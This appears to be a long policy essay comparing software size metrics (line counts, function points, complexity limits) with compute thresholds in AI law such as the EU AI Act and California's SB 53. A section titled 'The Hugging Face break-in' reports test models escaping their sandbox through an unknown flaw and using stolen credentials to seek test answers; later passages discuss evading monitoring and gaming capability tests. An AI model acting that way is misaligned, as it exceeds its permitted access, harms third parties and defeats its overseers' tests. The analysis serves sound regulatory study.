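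In 1974 Gerald Weinberg and Edward Schulman published an experiment in which five programming teams did the same task. Each team had a different goal: the least effort, the fewest statements, the least memory, the clearest program or the clearest output. The researchers then ranked the teams on all five goals.

| Team's goal | Effort | Statements | Memory | Program clarity | Output clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
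| Least effort | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Fewest statements | 2–3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Least memory | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Clearest program | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Clearest output | 2–3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the five teams came first on their own goal, and the other came second. Each of the four winners also came last on something else.

Each goal had only one team, so differences in skill could explain some of this result, and ranks don't show how far apart the teams were. But chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If the goals had made no difference, each team would have had a one-in-five chance of ranking first on its own goal, and four or more teams would have done so less than 1% of the time.

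The team asked to write the fewest statements is the most relevant to AI thresholds, because it was trying to keep a size number down. Its program was the shortest of the five and used little memory. The code was about average in readability, but the output was the least clear. Nobody asked a team to write as many statements as possible, so the experiment doesn't show how much programmers would pad their code if they had a reason to.

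### Minus 2,000 lines

The best-known story about line counts comes from Andy Hertzfeld, who worked with the programmer Bill Atkinson on Apple's original Macintosh. MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012) reprints his account, and *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code* (Shustek, 2010) gives a shorter version with his permission.

In early 1982 Apple was trying to finish the software for its Lisa computer within six months. Managers told every engineer to hand in a form each Friday that included the number of lines of code they had written that week. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of QuickDraw, the Lisa's graphics software, using a simpler and more general method. The new version ran almost six times faster and was about 2,000 lines shorter, so he wrote "-2000" on the form. A couple of weeks later, the managers stopped asking him to fill it out.

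Atkinson thought that counting lines encouraged bloated code, but he ignored the incentive, so the story isn't evidence that it did. It shows that excellent work can score terribly on a line count. Hertzfeld says he isn't sure how the managers reacted, and he doesn't say whether the other engineers had to keep filling out the form.

Evidence of actual padding is harder to find. DaedTech's *Alternatives to Lines of Code* (2016) claims that developers can easily game line counts by adding useless code, but gives no example. It also repeats a remark, supposedly by Bill Gates, that measuring programming by lines is like measuring aircraft building by weight, but says it has no original source for the quote.

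Steve Ballmer, then a senior Microsoft executive, made a better-documented complaint in the 1996 television series *Triumph of the Nerds*. He said that when Microsoft and IBM worked together, IBM wanted to base payment on thousands of lines of code. Microsoft objected that it shouldn't earn less because a developer found a way to do a job in 4,000 lines instead of 20,000. Ballmer was on one side of that dispute, and he described a bad incentive, not a case of padding. Programmers who pad their code have good reason to keep quiet about it, so the lack of documented cases doesn't show that padding is rare.

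### Function points in contracts

Blank lines and comments don't add function points, so a supplier that wants a higher count has to add functions or interpret the counting rules generously. In Kemerer's test, trained counters from the same organisation differed by about 12%, so a customer could easily mistake a slightly inflated count for an honest disagreement.

In 2013 the Object Management Group (OMG), a standards body, was preparing a standard for counting function points automatically from source code. Someone objected that developers who know about the measurement may add functions to make the software look bigger. OMG's *AFP 1.0 FTF* (2013) records the reply that the problem lies in how people use the counts, not in the specification. That is reasonable up to a point, but a customer who pays by the function point is using the counts in a way that gives developers a reason to add functions.

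Huijgens, Gousios and van Deursen (2014), in *Pricing via Functional Size*, studied a contract between a European telecom company and its Indian supplier. The two companies set the price of each project with a formula:

price = α × (function points)^β

The constant β was about 0.75, so larger projects cost less per point, which gave the supplier a reason to prefer small ones. Splitting a 160-point project into four 40-point projects leaves the total size unchanged but raises the total price by 41%, because 4 × 40^0.75 is 1.41 times 160^0.75.

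The average project size fell from 168 points in 2012–2013 to 68 from 2014 on, though the later figure includes forecasts for unfinished projects. The ten projects finished during the pilot averaged 25 points and cost €1,537 per point to build and test. Sixteen earlier projects by the same supplier had averaged 183 points and cost €813 per point.

The figures are consistent with gaming but don't prove it. One respondent to the study's survey complained that the supplier was dividing its offers into small pieces. But the customer's own managers were responsible for combining projects into releases, and Huijgens and colleagues found no explanation for the fall in size. They also calculated that combining small projects carefully would have saved only 4% in 2014.

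The function point counts caused little trouble. The two companies' counts were close, and 88% of those surveyed wanted to keep the system, some with improvements. Most of the arguments shifted from the price to preparing the requirements for counting and the supplier's requests to exempt projects from the formula. By the end of the pilot, the formula set the price for only 27% of the customer's IT spending.

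Governments buy software this way too. Brazil's federal audit court interviewed IT managers at ten federal bodies in 2015 and found that these bodies increasingly paid for results, notably in function points, instead of staff time. The audit summary, *Avaliação do Modelo de Contratação de Desenvolvimento de Software*, does not mention inflated counts. On prices, it warns that very low bids may lead to poor work.

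### Quotas and limits

A size limit rewards people for reducing the number, unlike a productivity quota, which rewards them for increasing it. Atkinson's rewrite scored −2,000 lines under Apple's system, but a company that limited the length of its programs would have approved of it.

Compute thresholds work like limits, so complexity limits are the closer precedent. Shape of Code's *McCabe's cyclomatic complexity and accounting fraud* (2018) gives an example of how little a lower complexity score can mean. A function makes four yes-or-no choices in a row, so it has a complexity of 5 and 16 routes through it. A programmer then moves each choice into a separate small function. The main function now scores 1 and each new one scores 2, which raises the total from 5 to 9, but the program still has 16 routes.

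A reader of the blog, Michael Tempest, replied that such a split can be worthwhile because each piece may be easier to understand. He added that programmers can split a function well or badly, and the complexity score doesn't show which they have done. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones (2018), who writes the blog, supported measuring functions together with the functions they call. Splitting would then improve the score much less.

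Automatic tools can now split functions. In tests reported in *Supporting single responsibility through automated extract method refactoring* (2023), both resulting functions had lower complexity than the original in 73% of cases. The drop is largely arithmetic, because the original's decisions are divided between two functions.

*An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) offers better evidence on whether splitting long methods helps. It compares single methods of more than 24 lines with groups of small methods that add up to the same length, by how often programmers later changed or repaired them. Across 23 projects and five measures, the small methods did better in 84 of 115 comparisons, but the difference was negligible in 85. Splitting therefore seems to be harmless on average and sometimes useful. However, the study inferred the splits from the structure of the code,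 so it doesn't show what happens when programmers split a method only to satisfy a rule.

### One team with a limit of 10

Pinto and de Souza (2022), in *Cognitive-Driven Development Helps Software Teams to Keep Code Units Under the Limit!*, followed a team at the Brazilian company Zup Innovation that was building software to manage training courses. The programmers gave each class points for branches, conditions, error handling and connections to other code. They were supposed to treat any class with more than 10 points as seriously as one that didn't run.

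Most of the code did stay small. The average class had 59 lines, and average class size levelled off early while the software kept growing. The team credited the limit, but there was no comparison with a similar team that had no limit, and de Souza was the team's chief technology officer.

At the peak, 14% of classes were over the limit. The programmers split some of the most important ones into several files, often with names like "PartialClass$1" and "PartialClass$2". Splitting a class this way meets the limit without making the class simpler, and the programmers admitted that it could confuse a newcomer.

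They couldn't split the classes that define the format of messages between services, because that would have changed the messages. They raised the limit to 20 for those classes.

The longest method in the software had 70 lines, about ten times the average. Its class had exactly 10 points, which was within the limit, so the engineers saw no reason to shorten the method. Pinto and de Souza report that the team hardly ever reworked code that was under the limit. I think this is the most useful finding for AI regulation, because nobody was gaming the limit. The programmers used it to decide which code to examine, and stopped examining code below it.

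### Chips designed for export limits

Nvidia designed its chips for China around the thresholds in US export rules. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of chips that exceeded a certain computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so the rule didn't cover it. Nvidia later made a similar version of its faster H100, called the H800, which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange condition and added one based on computing speed per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but reads its memory faster, which makes it useful for running finished models. In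 April 2025 the government began to require a licence to export the H20. Nvidia designed these chips openly, and each was weaker on something the rule measured, but the company could choose the weakness that mattered least to its customers.

### What a compute threshold rewards

Unlike a programmer at Zup, an AI developer can go over the limit and accept the duties, or use less compute and avoid them. The appeal of a smaller model depends on how far above the threshold the developer planned to go.

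Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations and considers stopping at 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the scaling formula with its corrected constants, stopping there would raise the loss by only about 0.003. The company would save about $1.5 million in computing at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices and avoid the cost of the EU's duties. If it had planned 5 × 10^25 operations, stopping at the same point would raise the loss by about 0.024.

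A company with billions in revenue is unlikely to accept a noticeably weaker model to avoid some testing and paperwork. The temptation to stay below the threshold is greatest for smaller developers whose plans only slightly exceed it. The EU reduces this temptation by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

Developers have little reason to pad their compute, because 10^24 useless operations would cost about $700,000 at the same prices and no threshold law rewards developers for using more. That could change if governments or investors started to rank developers by the compute they use.

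### Whether developers have changed their training

There is no well-documented case of a developer changing a training run to stay under a legal threshold. The laws are new, and a company that did so would have little reason to announce it.

Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan's explanation, that better methods reduced the compute needed, is more plausible than deliberate avoidance of the threshold. Anthropic has proposed a federal threshold of 10^25, which would be an odd request from a company keeping its models small to escape regulation. Avoidance would also gain a company little under California's law if it had trained even one model above 10^26, since it would still be a frontier developer.

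Economists can look for this kind of behaviour without asking about motives, by checking whether unusually many cases fall just below a threshold. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that unusually many French firms stay just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour laws start to apply. If AI developers respond to thresholds in the same way, an unusual number of models should have training compute just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

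Nobody outside the companies could run that test today. Even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, so models clustered at 9 × 10^24 would appear spread between 3 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^25. Developers also don't have to notify the Commission about models below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the Commission is least likely to have the most informative totals.

### When avoidance looks like progress

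Even exact totals would not show why a company used less compute than it planned. Suppose three companies each plan to use 1.5 × 10^25 operations but report 9 × 10^24. One has found better training data and gets the model it wanted with less compute. Another accepts a weaker model to stay under the EU's threshold of 10^25 and avoid the duties that come with crossing it. The third gets the model it wanted by using additional compute that the law does not count.

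Tests could identify the weaker model but might not distinguish between the other two. A regulator worried about danger has the same reason to examine both. The company with better data hasn't evaded the rule, but its model is as capable as one that would have crossed the threshold. Motive matters much less for deciding which models to test than for deciding whether to punish a company.

A threshold might encourage companies to train more efficiently. But they already want to use less compute because it saves money, so the law probably adds little incentive except near the threshold. A regulator who saw compute fall after a law took effect couldn't assume that the law had caused it.

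Legislators have more control over what the total includes. If a law counts one kind of work and leaves out another that can partly replace it, developers have a reason to prefer the uncounted kind. Generating synthetic data, which the EU counts and California's law doesn't list, is one example. Developers had good technical reasons to use synthetic data before any of these laws existed, so its use isn't evidence that they are trying to avoid a threshold. As the telecom contract showed, two sides can agree on how to count and still argue about what the count should cover.

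## Using a size number as a first screen, and keeping it current

Size metrics helped software teams most when a high value prompted someone to review the code, and when the team recalculated its limits as new data came in. Compute thresholds lead to a closer review only in some places, and nobody has yet recalculated one written into a statute.

### A limit that prompts a review

McCabe's original rule made programmers break up or redo almost any module above 10. Twenty years later, he and Arthur Watson relaxed it in *Structured Testing* (1996), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Programmers could now either keep a module within the limit or explain in writing why they had exceeded it. A team could also choose a higher limit if it had advantages such as experienced staff and a comprehensive test plan, and accepted the extra testing. The guide mentions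 that some teams had done well with a limit of 15.

Suppose a courier company's software has two modules over the limit. One scores 21 because it looks up the price zone for each of 20 countries, and a reviewer can see within a minute that it is only a list. The other scores 12 and handles refunds for late and damaged parcels. The reviewer spends an afternoon on it and finds a mistake. The limit worked as a first screen because it selected both modules for review, even though the harmless one scored higher.

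The EU's presumption at 10^25 operations resembles the NIST rule because a developer can contest it, while California allows no exceptions. California also doesn't require any state official to test a model that crosses 10^26. In Illinois, outside auditors will mostly check whether companies follow their own frameworks. The European Commission can evaluate models itself. A first screen is useful only if somebody then examines the models it selects, and the American laws leave most of that work to the companies.

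Code under the limit needs some attention too. Programmers at Zup Innovation, who limited each class to 10 points, hardly ever reworked classes within that limit. A regulator could avoid this habit by testing a few randomly chosen models below the threshold. If 100 models fall between 10^24 and 10^25 operations and five of them are dangerous, testing 20 gives a 68% chance of including at least one dangerous model. The Commission could then designate any dangerous model it found.

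### Limits taken from real systems

McCabe chose his limit of 10 from experience. In *Deriving Metric Thresholds from Benchmark Data* (2010), Tiago Alves, Christiaan Ypma and Joost Visser calculated limits from 100 Java and C# systems. They measured the complexity of every method, weighted it by the method's number of lines, and counted each system equally regardless of its size. They found that 70% of the code fell below a complexity of 6, 80% below 8 and 90% below 14, so McCabe's 10 was a decent guess at where unusually complex code begins.

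The weighting makes a big difference because most methods are tiny. Here is an invented system of 1,000 methods.

| Methods | Lines in each | Complexity | Share of methods | Share of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5 | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 90 | 30 | 7 | 9% | 30% |
| 10 | 180 | 30 | 1% | 20% |

The 90% mark falls at a complexity of 1 if every method counts equally, but at 30 if methods are weighted by their number of lines. A limit of 1 would flag any method that contains a decision.

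Legislators who wanted to set a compute threshold this way would face the same choice between counting every model equally and weighting each by its number of users. Developers publish enormous numbers of small models that hardly anyone uses, so if every model counted equally, the top tenth would start at a very low compute figure. Weighting by users would give a much higher threshold.

Neither figure would show where danger begins, because a tenth of the code lies above the 90% mark whether the programs are excellent or terrible. The method is better suited to a regulator whose fixed staff can examine only a limited number of models a year, and it works only if the calculation is repeated regularly. The Software Improvement Group, the Dutch consultancy where Alves and his colleagues developed the method, recalibrates its code ratings every year using its clients' source code. To recalibrate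 a compute threshold, a regulator would need compute totals from developers below it, who currently have no duty to report them.

### Refitting a formula

Boehm's team rebuilt COCOMO in the 1990s because the old version no longer suited the way people developed software. In COCOMO II, the exponent on program size varies from 0.91 to about 1.23 depending on five ratings, such as how familiar the team is with this kind of product. With average ratings the exponent is 1.10, so the estimate for a 100,000-line program is 2.94 × 100^1.10, or about 465 staff-months, before 17 further adjustments.

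The first refit, in 1997, used 83 projects. In that data, writing code for other projects to reuse appeared to take less work, although programmers know it takes more. Too few of the projects had written much reusable code for the data to be reliable, so the team gave the fitted values a weight of only 10% and experts' estimates 90%.

By 2000 the team had data on 161 projects and a statistical method that gave the data more weight where the evidence was clear. The share of estimates within 30% of actual effort rose from 52% to 75%, and to 80% when each organisation had its own constant. These figures slightly overstate the formula's accuracy, because the team tested it on projects they had also used to fit it.

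Nobody could do the same for a compute threshold today, because no regulator has a record of how much harm models of different sizes have done, as Boehm's team had of the staff-months each project took. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, presents the law as a way to get such evidence, since it makes companies disclose how they manage risk and report incidents. But the law covers only incidents with models above 10^26 operations. Using those reports to move the threshold would be like choosing a complexity limit after recording faults only in modules that score above 10. The results might justify a higher limit, but they couldn't show that the limit was already too high.

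### Choosing the goal before the metric

Victor Basili, whose comparison of 19 programs made line count "the metric to beat", also developed a rule for choosing metrics. An organisation should first state its goal, then ask questions that would show whether it is getting there, and only then pick metrics to answer them. *The Goal Question Metric Approach* (1994), by Basili, Gianluigi Caldiera and Dieter Rombach, gives the example of a project manager who wants to deal with change requests faster. One question is how long requests take now, which the manager can answer without counting lines of code, by measuring the average time and the share of cases that take too long.

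Applied to AI law, the method separates several goals that people often attach to the same threshold.

| Goal | Question | Suitable number |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which models to test | Could this model match the best ones? | Planned training compute, early test scores |
| Spare companies that can't afford the duties | How much would compliance cost them? | Revenue |
| Learn about accidents | How often do models get around their developers' controls? | Count of escapes and near misses |
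| Slow down development | How fast are models improving? | Capability scores, pretraining loss |

Compute is a reasonable measure only for deciding which models to test. If a legislator finds that the state isn't hearing about accidents, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 won't fix the problem.

Tom DeMarco, an American software consultant, went further and questioned whether measurement deserved so much attention. His 1982 book *Controlling Software Projects* opened with the line "You can't control what you can't measure." In a 2009 article, *Software Engineering: An Idea Whose Time Has Come and Gone?*, he concluded that the book's advice had been wrong at the time and was no longer relevant, and that he no longer thought metrics were essential.

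DeMarco compared two projects that would each cost about $1 million. One would produce $1.1 million of value and the other more than $50 million. A 10% overrun would wipe out the profit on the first, so its manager has to monitor it closely, but the same overrun would hardly matter on the second. DeMarco concluded that companies that need tight control are probably working on projects of little value.

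This is a good argument about business software, where the company that loses control of a project also bears most of the loss. It is much weaker for AI safety, because a model could earn its developer billions and still seriously harm people who had no part in the decision to build it. A large expected profit is therefore no reason to measure less.

### Who can change the numbers

The EU and California both expected their thresholds to go out of date, but they gave the job of updating them to different people.

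| | EU, 10^25 | California, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | European Commission | California Department of Technology |
| Who decides | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states' governments object | The Legislature, by passing a new law |
| When | Whenever necessary | A report by 1 January each year, starting in 2027 |
| Purpose | To reflect the state of the art | To cover models and developers at the frontier |

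Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation it adopts itself. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The Commission can also supplement compute with benchmarks and other indicators.

The Commission hasn't used its power to change the threshold, which remains at 10^25. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. An argument against changing it is legal predictability, since a company planning next year's training run needs to know which rules will apply. The Commission moved much faster with its non-binding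 threshold for general-purpose models, which it raised tenfold within three months.

California's officials can only recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust them by regulation, but legislators removed that power while responding to the bill's opponents. The California Department of Technology now reviews the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and match any federal definition that serves the law's purposes. It must also take advice from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and favour simple definitions that can be applied before training and that outsiders can check.

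Training compute would meet all of these criteria quite well, but none of them is directly about whether the definition picks out dangerous models. The definition's stated purpose, to cover models at the frontier, is more demanding. Anthropic has disclosed that some of its 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, many of the company's models were far below that level. The Department stopped taking public comments on 1 June, six months before the disclosure.

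The US government has spent decades revising a size number in its export limits on computers. Until 2006 the rules rated a computer by its "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials raised the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia from 7,000 in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002, because ordinary computers kept reaching it. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes, pointed out in 2000 that a buyer could get around the limit by linking many computers that were each under it. In 2006 the Commerce Department switched to a new metric, adjusted peak performance, which counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives processors designed to process long lists of numbers three times the weight of others. It then had to keep raising the new limit too.

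### The Hugging Face break-in

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how, in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It put the models in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers whose only connection to the internet was a service that fetched software libraries.

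The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and got in partly by using stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

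California's law didn't require OpenAI to report any of this. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that according to the state the incident fell short of SB 53's "reporting threshold". The phrase refers to the definition of a critical safety incident, not to a size number. In explaining why no report was required, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, emphasises that the models were still in testing.

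The text of SB 53 supports KQED's explanation that the break-in fell outside the law's definition of an incident. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt in the break-in. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which involves mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. It is debatable whether a hacking test counts as a test of deception.

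OpenAI hasn't published the models' training compute, so an outsider can't confirm that it was above 10^26 operations, but the same break-in by a model trained with 10^27 operations would also have gone unreported. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, had the same compute threshold but a wider definition of an incident, which included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. That definition might well have covered the break-in.

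In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. According to Constantin, OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to it. The request would not change the law's compute threshold.

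Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of experts for advice, and his office published their report on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Under these recommendations, the state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. It would also set baseline standards for all AI companies, replacing those that companies now write for themselves.

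Wider incident reporting would close the gap that the break-in exposed. The baseline standards are a bigger change, because "all AI companies", read literally, includes a start-up with three employees. Legislators may restore a size test to protect such firms. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

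### Adding a revenue test

California's lawmakers added revenue to the compute test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They first set the revenue limit at $100 million, and had raised it to $500 million by the time of a second Assembly analysis.

Revenue is a sensible guide to which companies can afford an audit or a safety team, and accountants already check it, but it has little to do with danger. It also lags, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that earns $450 million in 2026 and $1.35 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028, by which time it may have released several models.

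Requiring developers to meet both tests can only cover fewer of them than compute alone. That helps with harmless models above the compute threshold but does nothing about capable ones below it. Requiring them to meet either test would cover rich companies with efficient models, but also any that train a small model for their own customer service.

A revenue limit would also become outdated. If it stays at $500 million while prices rise and the industry grows, more companies will cross it every year. Revenue would be harder to game than lines of code, since few companies would turn away customers to avoid an audit. They could split the business into several firms, but California already adds affiliates' revenue together.

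### A threshold that moves with the largest models

Kumar and Manning examined a moving threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. It would update automatically, much as the Software Improvement Group's code ratings do, but one company could raise it for everyone else with a larger training run.

Basing the threshold on the third-largest run would keep the leading developer from raising it just by using more compute. Suppose last year's three largest runs used 10^27, 4 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations. A threshold of one-tenth of the third-largest run would be 3 × 10^25, compared with 10^26 if it were based on the largest, and it would stay the same if the leader used ten times more. If regulators announced the threshold each January for the year ahead, developers could plan for it.

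A threshold that moves with the largest training runs is the only design that could give a developer a reason to pad compute. A leading developer might run a wasteful training job to raise the threshold above its smaller models. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^27 operations cost about $700 million, so this would be a very expensive way to avoid testing and paperwork. Efficient training is a more serious problem, because the threshold adjusts for growth in the largest runs but not for better methods. A company that needs a tenth of its rivals' compute could stay just below the threshold with a model as good as theirs.

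### Rules for developers

The Hugging Face break-in is a good reason to regulate companies as well as their finished models. One of the models involved was unreleased, and the failures were in OpenAI's sandbox and monitoring, which serve many models. A company-wide rule would also remove any advantage of splitting work among several models that each stay under a threshold.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several measures of a developer, including a valuation above $10 billion, annual AI research spending above $500 million, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training a system with more than 10^26 operations. A commission could adjust the compute figure.

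In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose measuring how a company divides its total computing capacity and having an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, 64% goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, including safety. They want companies to move compute out of capability research and into other uses. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

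The Hugging Face models did not have to finish training or reach the market to do damage, and a disclosure of this kind would at least include the compute that went into them. But the categories would be much harder to define than training compute. For example, an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could be classed as safety research or capability research. Companies would have a strong reason to choose the category that suited them, much as the parties to the telecom contract argued over which projects the pricing formula should cover.

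A cap set as a share of capacity also permits more research as capacity grows. Kumar and Manning use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the whole world. If a company's capacity grew at that rate, 15% of it after a year would equal about 62% of the original total, so the company could do almost as much capability research as before the cap. That fits Larsen and Dean's estimate of the delay. They accept that a year is probably not enough and that governments would need to use it to set up something more lasting.

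Any rule based on a developer's size also misses the small team with a dangerous model.

### Capability tests

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agree with Heim and Koessler that compute should determine which models to test and that the test results should determine the safeguards. Ideally, they argue, the choice of safeguards would depend on risk itself. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI has no comparable record of accidents, so they would use risk estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds.

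A capability threshold keeps its meaning better than a compute threshold does. Better chips and training methods don't change what it means for a model to help a novice make a dangerous virus, although better defences might make that help less harmful. Capability tests do go out of date, because models learn to solve them or find the answers in their training data. Models may also look for the answers elsewhere, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did.

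That incident also shows that testing dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, particularly when a developer has to switch off safeguards to get an accurate result.

A developer can lower a model's capability score by giving it fewer attempts, less time or worse tools, and an honest tester might do the same through inexperience. This doesn't require changing the model, whereas programmers who want a lower complexity score have to change the code. Koessler and colleagues see a similar problem with risk thresholds, which give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Independent testers would help if they had enough access and time, but they can't test every model, so a cheap first filter is still necessary.

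### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures partly because he wants AI companies to agree on common limits. As quoted by Davidmanheim, he proposes that they commit not to pass a certain level, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Having to stop there would be a much heavier consequence than any compute threshold now has. OpenAI staff said afterwards that they weren't making a specific proposal, and that adjusting for the companies' different ways of dividing text into tokens would not be hard.

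Pretraining loss has one clear advantage over compute, because a fair comparison of losses would rank the better text predictor first no matter how much compute its rival had wasted. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, according to a summary by 凤凰网. Loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning. A company could also worsen a model's loss at almost no cost without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments,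 the simulated tasks in which models practise, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The gaming objection is the closest match to the software evidence. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a company's model has a loss of 0.69. The company trains the model to avoid some rare spellings, which make up 0.2% of the test text. The probability the model gives the correct token in those places falls from 10% to 0.001%. That adds ln(10,000), or 9.2, to the loss on each of those tokens and 0.018 to the average. The model now scores 0.708, so the company can carry on, and users would barely notice the change. This is about as difficult as reformatting the delivery function to save three lines.

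Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an even simpler case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite loss, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. They expect auditors to catch anything so blatant by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining the model to see whether the missing ability returns. They are less sure about honest changes, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens or a different training objective, because nobody could say for certain whether the company was gaming the limit.

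They also worry that, while the limit holds, companies would keep finding better training methods without using them in larger releases. If someone stole those methods, or a company abandoned the agreement, progress could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a similar concern from Anthropic.

Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing development, including Larsen's own proposal to reallocate compute. They think any delay now is valuable and that companies could amend the standard as its faults appeared. But they also consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a loss limit would come too late to hold back the capability that worries them most.

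Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining them with Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait for a time after training a frontier model before using it to develop stronger ones. A company would find it harder to fake four measures than one, but someone would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

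Loss would be less risky as a first screen than as a stopping point, because a company has much less reason to deliberately worsen its score when a good one leads only to more testing. Developers can also forecast loss before a large run, just as they can forecast compute. The forecast would still depend on the developers' private data, so a regulator would have to supply the test text and check the results.
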